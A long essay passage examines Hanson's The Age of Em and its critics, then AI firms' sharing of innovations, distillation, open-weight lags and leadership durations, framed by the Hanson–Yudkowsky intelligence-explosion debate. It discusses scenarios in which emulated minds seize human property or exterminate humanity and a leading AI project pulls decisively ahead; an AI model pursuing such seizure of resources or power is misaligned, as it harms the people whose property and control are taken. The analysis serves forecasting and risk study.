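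Humans would therefore depend on the machines' own need for property rights, which was why Hanson thought AIs would not plunder humans. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he argued that even superorganisms would need such rights, to stop copies of other ems from robbing or enslaving their members. He has compared humans in such a world to people choosing a foreign country to retire to, who need the inhabitants to respect their property but not to share their values. He included the condition that the machines apply the same law to humans as to each other.

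Nothing guarantees that condition. The United States enforced contracts among settlers while it took land from Native Americans, and German companies traded under ordinary commercial law while the Nazi state seized Jewish businesses. Governments can protect one group's property and take another's if everyone can tell the groups apart, and ems could easily distinguish humans from ems. Hanson's argument is stronger if humans and ems own shares in the same companies, or if ems differ so much from one another that each group fears its own property might be taken next.

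The ems must also have little to gain from robbing humans. Taking the humans' share would double the ems' income if humans received half of all income, but would add only about 1 percent if humans received 1 percent, and the ems might not think that worth the disruption. Human owners would therefore be in the most danger early on, when they still owned most of the capital and the new institutions had hardly begun to work.

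The ems must also expect to need those institutions in the future. The Alices, who are about to die, have little reason to protect a legal system that will soon evict them. A guaranteed retirement would give them a reason. But Hanson thought that em societies that managed without such guarantees would have a substantial competitive advantage. If so, competition would tend to remove this protection.

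Hanson's argument works best when there are many independent owners, each too weak to rewrite the rules. If Shulman is right about superorganisms, there may be only a few large powers. They could keep the peace among themselves with treaties and joint inspections, as Shulman proposes, without including humans in the agreement.

Finally, humans who want to live on investments need their property rights to last. If ems run a thousand times faster than people, thirty years for a human is 30,000 years of em politics, more than ten times as long as any human legal system has lasted.

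## The society described in The Age of Em

Hanson's 2008 posts followed the emulation race only as far as the first sales and the start of faster growth. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), he asked how an economy full of ems would work once it had settled down, rather than who would win the race. His questions included what ems would earn, where they would live and what would happen to ordinary people.

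### How Hanson built the scenario

The idea is much older than the book. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an essay for the futurist magazine Extropy, Hanson supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. In that case, computers might match the brain's processing power long before programmers could match its abilities. Researchers could still learn how each small unit of the brain turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, then scan a whole brain and rebuild it unit by unit. He compared this to moving old software to a new type of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding how the software works.

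The book depends on this ignorance. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012), a talk he gave while developing the scenario, Hanson treated each em as an "opaque black box" that people can run or copy but cannot take apart. Nobody can extract the part that plays music or merge two copies that have diverged. Ems therefore keep ordinary human personalities, so Hanson can apply social scientists' knowledge of people to them.

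He also assumed light regulation and competitive markets, because economists make their most reliable predictions about such markets and can use them as a standard for judging possible rules. He did not claim that either was certain or desirable. Hanson assumed many competing ems from the start, which limits what the book can contribute to the debate with Yudkowsky. It can show how a distributed economy might work, but not that one project would fail to take it over.

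The last major assumption is that ems arrive before other machines can do most human work. Hanson expected ems in about a century, up from the two to six decades he had projected in 2008. He put other human-level AI two to four centuries away, because AI researchers he asked informally said their fields had come only 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability in twenty years. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected, in his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, that Hanson had preferred these conversations to published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, and apparently had not asked any neuroscientists when emulation would be possible.

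Hanson later told The Jim Rutt Show that ems would not have to be better than other software at everything. If they were still the best choice for a substantial share of jobs, the book would describe those jobs, and other machines would do the rest. This makes the assumption less demanding, but there will still be no em economy if software overtakes people at nearly all work before anyone can build an em.

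In *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a 2015 George Mason University proposal for later research, Hanson described his method as mostly opportunistic and qualitative. He took simple, standard results from many disciplines and applied each one wherever it seemed relevant. For example, he used the ages at which artists do their best work to argue that most working ems would be near the most productive age for their job. He thought formal models were too slow and narrow for a first look at a whole society.

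Hanson expected the analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and for at least 10 percent overall. Alexander thought these figures were modest but found the amount of detail strange, since the book has two pages on how ems might swear. He also doubted Hanson's evidence that long-range forecasting works. One of Hanson's examples was a list of predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later. Alexander counted 28 predictions and judged only eight of them to be at least partly right.

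### From copying to clans

Hanson derived the economy from the premise that anyone can copy an em. In the 1994 essay, he imagined an em who works as a contract lawyer and does not mind whether more copies of her exist. She would agree to a new copy if it could earn enough to make its life worth living. If wages were well above that level, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its salary. A few lawyers like her would keep making copies until the wage fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. Lawyers who wanted more would lose their jobs, even though the number of lawyers had grown.

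In Hanson's earlier growth model, cheap machine workers already pulled wages down. In The Age of Em, wages fall close to subsistence, which for an em means the cost of its computer, power, cooling and communications. But if one person is much better at a job than anyone else, that person's copies could agree to limit their numbers and charge more, as a software company charges more for a program than it costs to copy. Wages therefore fall close to subsistence only in jobs where several candidates are about equally good.

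Low wages make employers selective. If a million copies of the best lawyer can be hired for little more than they cost to run, few firms will want the second best. Hanson compared this to recorded music, in which a few performers can supply everyone. He said in *Episode 60* of Voices in AI that most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive people, and that a typical em would compare with a typical human the way a Nobel laureate or Olympic champion does today. He expected the first scans to destroy the brain. He also expected companies to start by scanning adults at the peak of their careers, but soon to want younger people who could adapt more easily. This could create demand for scanning children, which he expected many people to resist.

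All the copies descended from one scanned person form a clan. If 300 people are the source of three trillion ems, the average clan has ten billion members, more than today's human population. Hanson expected clans to borrow money together, share legal responsibility and choose political representatives. A court cannot punish a copy that committed a crime and then ended, but it can fine the clan, which gives the clan a reason to control its members. An em who had never met a particular copy of George would still know what Georges are like, much as members of a small foraging band all know one another.

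The number of clans is less certain than the fall in wages. The number depends on how much one person can learn to do well and how much employers value variety. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that large families of copies might do badly in creative work because they think too much alike.

### Speed, distance and heat

An em on a faster computer thinks faster. Because a brain does many calculations at once, Hanson assumed that doubling an em's speed would roughly double its cost, up to about ten million times human speed. He estimated that a typical em would run 1,000 times faster than a person.

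Suppose an em costs $1,000 a year to run at human speed. At 1,000 times that speed, it costs $1 million a year but does a thousand years of work, so each year of work still costs $1,000. An eight-hour working day takes about 29 seconds.

The disadvantage of running faster is that distances seem much greater. Ems can meet in virtual reality while their computers are far apart, but only if the signal delay is too short to notice. Hanson put the maximum distance at 1,000 kilometers for ems at 16 times human speed, 60 kilometers at 256 times, and one meter at 16 million times. Each distance is about 16,000 kilometers divided by the em's speed as a multiple of human speed. Light takes about a tenth of a second to travel 16,000 kilometers and back, which is roughly the fastest human reaction time.

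The em in the example could therefore talk naturally with colleagues up to 16 kilometers away. If it called someone 4,000 kilometers away, roughly the distance from New York to Los Angeles, even a signal at the speed of light would take 27 milliseconds to make the round trip. The em would experience this as a 27-second pause, and a one-hour flight as six weeks.

Ems who work together would crowd into a few dense cities. The fastest would live in the center, pay the highest rents and have the highest status, and many would be managers. Hanson imagined a firm of 341 employees in which each manager supervises four people. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend much of their time in meetings. A single em running 21 times faster could do all their jobs, which would eliminate the meetings they hold with one another.

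Heat limits how closely ems can live, so *The Age of Em* discusses cooling pipes at length. In 1994, Hanson described an em with a body 7 millimeters tall that runs about 260 times faster than a person and uses 16 watts. He thought billions of them could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. A billion would use 16 gigawatts, about as much electricity as 16 large nuclear reactors produce, and nearly all of it would turn into heat inside the building.

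Most ems would not need physical bodies. Hanson guessed that about 80 percent of their work would be office work in virtual reality. The other 20 percent would need bodies sized to suit the job, from tiny ones in miniature factories to ones as large as a supertanker.

### Short-lived copies and slow retirement

Many ems would exist for only one task. Hanson called such a copy a spur and used research on mental fatigue to estimate how long it would last. People's mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent for each minute of rest, so an hour of work lowers it by about 6 percent. After that hour, an employer can replace the tired copy with a rested one, as Shulman's superorganisms would. Hanson therefore expected many tasks to take about an hour.

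In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Every copy does two hours of plumbing, then all but one end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day free and is copied a thousand times again the next morning. The plumber remembers working only two hours a day. But each day the copies work 2,000 hours in total and only one of them has the other 22 hours free, so about 99 percent of all the time lived is work.

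A software developer could divide a large project in the same way. She designs the main parts and makes a copy to write each one, and those copies make further copies for the smaller pieces. As the copies finish their pieces, most of them end, until one remains to test the whole system. Because nobody can merge minds, she does not remember writing most of it and has to rely on notes from other versions of herself.

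Copying would also disrupt friendships, since two friends might have different numbers of copies, and some copies would forget what they had talked about. Hanson's solution was to copy whole teams of perhaps a hundred or a thousand ems. Team members could make friends and fall in love with one another, then end or retire together.

Ems would have to retire because their minds would become less flexible after about a century of experience. An em that slows from 1,000 times human speed to human speed cuts its running costs by 99.9 percent. If its savings grow as fast as an economy that doubles every month, they can pay out about eight times their own value each year without shrinking. The em could then live indefinitely on savings equal to about six weeks of its former living costs, with the weeks measured as it experienced them before retiring. But if the age of ems lasts two calendar years,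 a retiree at human speed will experience only two years of it.

### Can an economy double every month?

Hanson assumed in most of the book that the em economy doubles every month. He based this partly on extrapolation from earlier growth modes and partly on how quickly factories can reproduce themselves. A machine shop can make machines similar in quantity and value to its own in one to three months. One 3D printer could make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Ems could multiply as fast as the factories that made their hardware, instead of taking twenty years to grow up as humans do.

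Bryan Caplan disputed this argument in a long criticism of the book for Econlib. He expected land-use rules, scarce resources and any job that ems did badly to slow growth far below Hanson's figure, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson answered that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry, and that his book described what would happen once the obstacles were gone. Caplan replied in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, on Bet On It, that faster growth runs into more and more obstacles. Even if ems arrived, he thought a one-in-a-million chance of the economy doubling monthly would be a generous estimate.

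One in a million is hard to justify, given that growth rates have jumped before. But Caplan is right that the printer is poor evidence for a whole economy. An em economy needs computer chips most of all, and a new chip factory currently takes years to build. Energy also limits growth. Twelve monthly doublings would make the economy about 4,000 times larger. If energy use grew in proportion, it would reach about two-thirds of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Monthly doubling could therefore continue for more than about a year only if ems produced far more with each unit of energy.

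### Ordinary people in the age of ems

As in Hanson's growth model, people would lose their jobs but could live on the capital they already owned. An investment of $10,000 that doubled every month would be worth $41 million after a year. In 1994, Hanson advised people to prepare by saving more and, if possible, trading part of their future wages for shares in investment funds.

Hanson wrote little else about humans, which Caplan found bizarre. Caplan wanted to know how happy people would be if everyone suddenly became rich and stopped working, how many children they would have, and what would happen to politics and religion. He also objected to calling them marginalized, since nobody pities shareholders for not building cars themselves. Hanson replied that humans might own the economy but could not manage its details. While a human owner spent two minutes reading a report, managers at typical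 em speed would live through 33 hours.

Hanson expected the age to last only a calendar year or two, which would be thousands of years for the faster ems. Caplan thought this made human property very unsafe. He calculated that if each generation of ems had even a 0.5 percent chance of seizing it, the chance would be about 40 percent per calendar year. His figure implies a hundred generations a year, or one every ten years of em time. With generations of 25 years, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Hanson replied that he had offered humans a reasonable hope of a safe retirement, not a guarantee. After they debated the book in October 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson gave a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. In a comment on Caplan's post for Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had meant at most 30 percent.

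### Would the minds stay human?

Alexander enjoyed the book but thought Hanson had not taken his own reasoning far enough. Hanson allowed for small changes to em minds, such as suppressing the desire for sex, but Alexander expected employers to go much further. They could give ems the equivalent of a stimulant that affected only the relevant parts of the brain and did no harm to a body, and control the ems' feelings of reward directly. Workers might then never think about anything except their tasks. Alexander compared the result to an "Ascended Economy", in which companies produce goods only for other companies and no human purpose remains. He suspected that Hanson had kept his ems recognizably human for the same reason that science-fiction films keep human pilots in their starships.

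Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that much of what looks like wasted time is useful. Breaks improve people's work even when they are already motivated, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and friendship help people cooperate. Competition would therefore favor repairing and adapting these features over removing them. He pointed out that Alexander, who wrote long essays while working full time as a psychiatrist, was the sort of person an em economy would copy.

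He gave another reason in *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a message to a mailing list. Redesigning a brain would be like trying to work out the general principles of finance from dozens of tangled old programs without the original source code. So changing minds may be very difficult, even if it is profitable.

These are good reasons to expect the first ems to resemble people, but weaker reasons to expect the resemblance to last. A reader of Hanson's reply noted that an em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power could take over a whole industry through its copies, so finding such changes would be enormously rewarding. Ems could also test each change on thousands of identical copies. At the typical em speed, two calendar years would give the world's best researchers 2,000 years to study the brain. Hanson's assumption that minds are black boxes would have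 to hold despite that research. He did not promise that it would, saying only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early part of the age. He had already written in 1994 that the age would end when people learned to merge or divide minds, or when other AI became cheap enough to compete.

Alexander also thought Hanson had applied a double standard. In the book, Hanson compared a local intelligence explosion to a comic-book plot with a "super-villain". Alexander replied that an AI quickly improving itself was no stranger than a civilization passing from humans to ems within a year or two. He was right that strangeness is no argument against either scenario. Hanson's arguments about how innovations spread are much stronger than the comic-book comparison.

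### Docile workers

Caplan accepted Hanson's technology for the sake of argument but thought Hanson had misjudged who would be copied. He argued that employers who could choose anyone would choose humble workaholics who have little private life and never complain. He also thought most people would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them and their owners could keep them as slaves. In *Robin's Turing Test*, published on Bet On It, he argued that docile slaves would be the most profitable because their owners would not have to spend anything on frightening them.

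If some ems did need frightening, Caplan thought threats would work. Hanson had argued that pain is a poor way to motivate skilled workers, and that nobody thinks torture would make the world's most productive people more productive. Caplan replied that the research behind this claim concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. He added that slave owners often set quotas badly because they did not know how much each slave could do, whereas an em's owner would know from watching its copies.

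Hanson asked Caplan how accurate the book was, given its assumptions. Caplan answered that if employers copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90 percent of the details were wrong (*Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Overcoming Bias). Hanson thought docility made little difference to most of the book. After reading up on the economics of slavery, he wrote in *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, that he still could not find a reason to expect all ems to be slaves, or to lack human personalities.

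Whether Caplan's figure is fair depends on which details count. Enslaved ems would run on the same hardware, produce the same heat and face the same signal delays as free ones. Their owners would still want copies of the best workers and short-lived spurs. But if ems cannot own property, vote or refuse work, then clans have no political power, few ems can save for retirement, and Hanson's chapters on love and culture describe very little of their lives. The physical and economic parts of the book are therefore better supported than the social ones. Caplan doubted that ems would be conscious, and wrote for Econlib (2016) that if they were not, his version would be a great outcome, because humans would be rich and safe and no one would suffer.

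### The same method without ems

Hanson wanted to apply the method to AI built from ordinary software. In his 2015 proposal, he assumed that human-level AI would come from steadily accumulating programs and tools, and that no single group would control it. He planned to spend the first year collecting models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, the second applying them to AI near the human level, and the third preparing the results for a wider audience. He expected this transition to be easier to forecast than the em transition, because software is useful even when it is far below the human level, so its effects appear gradually, while half of an emulation is worth almost nothing.

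Hanson first asked the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced technology, to fund the work. Open Philanthropy awarded him $277,435 over three years, as it announced in *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016), and added to the grant in July 2017. It hoped the research would lead to a book on AI, but the book had not appeared when Hanson spoke to Voices in AI, shortly before the paperback of *The Age of Em* came out. He said then that his latest book was *The Elephant in the Brain*, a study of hidden motives written with Kevin Simler.

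In the same interview, he said he saw no sign that AI was departing from the pattern of many small advances he had described in 2008. He therefore expected automation to keep replacing one kind of job at a time, as the technology for each became cheap enough. The AI that companies have since built is closer to this scenario than to the em economy, but the match is imperfect, because a large model trained on vast amounts of data is not a collection of separately written tools.

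## How AI firms have shared innovations and held leads

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky could only guess whether AI developers' discoveries would spread. Hanson expected that they would, while Yudkowsky expected them to stay where they were made. The industry has since shown which discoveries spread, how quickly, and what the leading firms manage to keep.

### A common design

Nearly all leading AI models are now neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers in small steps so that the network gives better answers. Most leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer cuts its input into small pieces, or tokens, turns each into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from the other tokens most relevant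 to it. The tokens can come from text, pictures or sound, so an improvement to the transformer can help with language, speech and image recognition at once.

In Hanson's terms, the transformer is architecture and the trained weights hold most of the content. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts the convergence on transformers as a clear success for Hanson, because the variety of incompatible designs that Yudkowsky saw at AI conferences in 2008 has mostly disappeared. A common design also makes other discoveries easier to copy, because an engineer who learns of a rival's improvement usually has a system it will work in.

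Developers also reuse content. A network that can recognize photographs has learned to detect edges, textures and shapes, so another team can keep most of it and retrain only the last part to sort medical scans. Adapting a language model to handle images is not enormously difficult. Engineers can also merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights.

Averaging two networks usually works only if both started as copies of the same trained network. Suppose two networks each have two internal units. In the first, unit 1 detects round things and unit 2 detects red things. In the second, these roles are swapped. After averaging, each unit responds half to roundness and half to redness, so the merged network cannot tell a red square from a blue ball. Networks that begin as copies tend to keep their units in the same order, which avoids this problem.

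Yudkowsky was therefore partly right that separately trained AIs cannot simply copy each other's concepts. Merging models also does little to keep the leading companies level, because they do not share the weights of their best models with rivals.

### Papers, imitation and staff

AI firms can share designs through research papers. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory that a transformer needs for long texts, and a training method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Larger laboratories can use these methods as easily as DeepSeek can, but they have become less open about their own work. By about the start of 2024, a participant in a discussion published by ChinaTalk was already describing the field as "closed-door research". This is only one informed remark, but it is consistent with companies' secrecy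 about how they train their best models.

Rivals can sometimes rebuild an unpublished method once they know it works. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's appearance, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much computing power.

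Language models have followed a similar pattern. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of machine-learning tasks, found that downloadable models took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Only four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a capable downloadable model of the same kind. Epoch AI estimates that R1 needed about a tenth as much computing power as o1, although its figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

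Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Some have moved from OpenAI to the much smaller French company Mistral. However, this movement also helps the leading firms, which can afford to hire from everyone else. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The essay suggests that higher pay is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

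The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Some of those experiments may test original ideas, but their scale suggests that copying the leaders' designs is far from automatic, since rivals who could learn everything they needed from the leaders would need few experiments of their own. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it.

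### Open weights

Releasing an open-weight model shares both design and content, because anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights. The release usually leaves out the training data and the record of failed experiments, so a rival with the finished model may still not know how to make the next one.

These downloadable models have become useful products. Cloutier, Kan and their colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. But they judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the newer Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

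The supply of open models depends on a few companies whose policies change. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open AI was the way forward. But in April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model without the weights, although it planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after the success of R1. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the most prominent open models used to come almost entirely from Meta and now come from China.

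A company that is behind can win users by giving its model away, and it loses little because better models already exist. If it takes the lead, it has much more to lose by continuing. Hanson's scenario depends on discoveries still spreading after one project gets ahead, but that project's owner then has the most reason to stop publishing them.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 90 percent and "Lyon" 5 percent, the student learns both figures. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished answers, so people now use the word more loosely to include training on those answers. A developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers, and trains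 its own model to answer the same way.

Training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's answers passes on content and hardly any design. It also avoids the problem of incompatible internal concepts, which Yudkowsky thought would keep improvements local. The student builds its own concepts as it learns, so it needs nothing from inside the teacher, and the two can have completely different designs.

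DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97 percent, and 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent in science, where guessing would give 25. Small models apparently learn to imitate a narrow skill more easily than a broad one.

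Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. Distillation also works poorly as a complete substitute for practice. To reason well in many settings, a model typically has to learn from its own large-scale trial and error, which requires chips and suitable practice tasks.

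Leading companies regard copying by distillation as a threat. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least ten million exchanges with Claude. Ten million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its student models. Google has made similar complaints, according to Fast Company Middle East. The accusations do not show how much of any rival's ability came from distillation, and these companies have an interest in blaming copying for their rivals' success. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on output from DeepSeek.

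Distillation makes it hard for a company to sell access to its best model while keeping what the model has learned to itself, because competitors could train their own models on any answer it sells. The company can limit this copying by refusing suspicious customers, or end it by keeping the model private. In the 2008 debate, Shulman suggested that the leader in an emulation race might delay sales for the same reason.

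### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The top model changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

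These figures show fierce competition, but they exaggerate how quickly companies lose their leads because they are counts of models, and a company can replace its own model at the top. Among publicly available models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took first place from the company's own GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, seven weeks after the older model came out. The new model scored only 1.6 points higher, with almost the same range of uncertainty, so the higher score might not reflect a real improvement.

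By September 2026 the top three scores were 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI found, so OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic amounted to about seven weeks of progress. But Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, by 167 to 164. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong, whose output series Hanson had used, discusses an analysis in which the top model's edge shrinks from 26 percent to 6 percent. He concludes that if the analysis is right, the market is no longer winner-take-all. The percentages mean little by themselves, because the index has no natural zero, but the small gaps in time between models support his conclusion.

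Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI measures the gap by finding the best open model on each day and the last date when closed models were at about its level. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar comparison for computer security, where a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives AISI's results from July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has more recent results, up to October 2026.

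| Comparison | Period or date | Average or estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Two Chinese open models behind closed ones, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open behind closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
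| Best open model behind closed ones, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of those samples. The delay rose to six months when the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The true delay may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, where developers cannot prepare for the questions.

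The lags in AISI's range also differ between short and long tasks. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In one of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been the best of its time, so it was more than seven months behind on this test.

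AISI found that the delay had narrowed since most of 2025, when it was between 6 and 10 months. Epoch AI's general index shows a slight widening, and its cyber estimate from October is close to the upper end of AISI's range. Open models have remained several months behind in these tests, but there is no consistent trend in the size of the gap. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models. When CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason, though those results do not prove it.

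All these measures compare an open model with past closed models. They don't estimate how long open developers will need to match today's best closed model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 warns against confusing the measured delay with the time needed to catch up. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, as yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The best closed model already scored 60. If a leader makes a sudden jump, the measured delay hardly changes at first, even though the others may need much longer to catch up.

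### The lead inside a laboratory

Release dates can understate a lead, because a developer may benefit from a model long before customers receive it. According to ChinaTalk, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. During that time OpenAI could use the model, while rivals could not study its outputs. Counting from the end of training extends GPT-4's year as the leading model to about nineteen months, unless rivals were also holding back strong models.

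Companies also give their best models to selected customers first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find weaknesses in software by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in the company's Project Glasswing were using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 major organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious weaknesses, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos. The timing suggests that early access was valuable, although other models may have contributed.

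A leading laboratory's internal lead is larger than its public lead only if it holds models back longer than its followers do. If every laboratory waits three months before each release, the two leads are the same. Suppose the leader releases a model six months after building it, and a rival releases an equally good one four months later, having built it only a month before. The public gap is four months, but the leader had its model nine months before the rival did.

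Open developers have a reason to release models quickly, since a better closed model is usually already available. Public data therefore probably understates how far they trail the leaders. It is less clear whether the data also understates the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because all three can hold models back. Epoch AI's index cannot resolve this, since it includes only models with enough public test results.

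Rivals also cannot copy computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Google as the largest owner of AI computing power. A PodRocket repost attributes to Epoch AI estimated shares of roughly 25 percent for Google, 11 percent each for Meta and OpenAI, and 6 percent for Anthropic. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026).

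This concentration leaves fewer potential leaders than there would be in the broad economy Hanson describes. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. But the concentration does not mean that one project is pulling ahead. Several of these companies compete directly, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft also rent computers to other AI developers, so they profit when those developers succeed.

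Hanson's assumption about sharing has held up much better than Yudkowsky's. Architectures converged, useful content turned out to be easy to transfer, and no company has kept a long public lead since GPT-4. But sharing happened only partly as Hanson expected. He imagined developers adding shared content to their products piece by piece, whereas companies mostly copy general methods, imitate the answers of one another's models, or download whole models. Much of this copying happens without the leader's consent, and the companies with the most chips also benefit from it.

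### What a four-month lead is worth

If ability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader

2^(L/d)

times as capable as its rival. With a four-month lead and a doubling time of four months, the leader is twice as capable. If ability doubled every two weeks, the same lead would contain almost nine doublings and make the leader about 400 times as capable. A seven-week lead, like OpenAI's over Anthropic in September 2026, would still mean an advantage of about 11 times.

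Over the past few years, rivals have copied leading AI firms quickly enough to keep up with current growth, but this doesn't rule out a local explosion. If a leader doubled every two weeks, rivals would have to discover what it had done, test the idea and train their own model within two weeks to stay within a factor of two.

Followers might speed up too, since they would also have AI systems to write code and run experiments. If growth and copying both became eight times faster, a four-month lead would shrink to about two weeks and still equal one doubling. Hanson's picture depends on followers keeping up in this way. But some steps are harder to shorten than others. If AI cut a rival's research time to nothing but training still took three months, a leader whose capability doubled every two weeks would be about 90 times as capable as the rival.

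Burtsev's model implies that slow training would limit the leader as well. New hardware would not help much either, because the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles only about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. To pull away, a project would need improvements it could install in its existing systems within days, while its rivals still had to retrain theirs.

A leading AI company could pull further ahead without complete secrecy from the start. Companies with more chips can run more copies of their best models on AI research, and Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow much larger within the next few years. It could widen the lead even if every company knew the same methods and the difference in computing power stayed the same. To catch up, rivals would have to copy results faster than the leader's AI researchers could produce new ones.

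## Scoring the debate's other predictions

Besides the spread of innovations, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about several things that later events could test. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tried to score these disagreements systematically in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, published on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts.

### How the 2023 review worked

A reviewer can easily cherry-pick a forecaster's successes or failures. To limit this, 1a3orn searched one fixed text, the roughly 700-page 2013 collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, for predictions on which the next fifteen years had provided strong evidence. 1a3orn worded each prediction so that Yudkowsky would affirm it and Hanson would deny it, then judged which man's view would have left a believer more surprised by what happened.

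This resembles the usual way of weighing evidence with probabilities. If one view gave an event a 60 percent chance and the other gave it 20 percent, a reader who sees the event happen should triple their odds on the first view. But Hanson and Yudkowsky rarely attached probabilities to these claims, so 1a3orn had to guess how surprised each would have been.

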